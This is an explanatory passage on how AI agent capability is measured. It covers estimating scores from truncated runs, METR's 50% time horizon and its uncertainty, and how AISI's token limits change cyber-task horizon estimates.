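Researchers often save money by recording one long run and calculating what it would have scored at smaller budgets. This shows what the agent had achieved by each point, but not how it would have planned if given the smaller limit, such as whether it would have started fewer subagents or submitted sooner. The score may still be a fair approximation. On two *OWE-Bench* tasks, runs with half the time scored about the same as full-length runs had at their halfway point.

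### Time horizon and running time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It is easily mistaken for the time an agent can work. The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve reached 50% at tasks that took people about 50 minutes.

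The horizon calculation doesn't use the agent's own running time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that is four times as fast finishes a two-hour task in 30 minutes, but the task still counts as two hours. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon without succeeding, as Opus 4.8 did during its six days of research. A long horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can forecast its running time or meet a deadline.

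The estimates can also be very uncertain. METR (2026) puts Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The token limit used in testing also affects results. For the most capable recent models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimated 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also appeared about 60% faster at the higher limit. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI still uses the lower limit for its main trend because it keeps results comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often on the available tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon.
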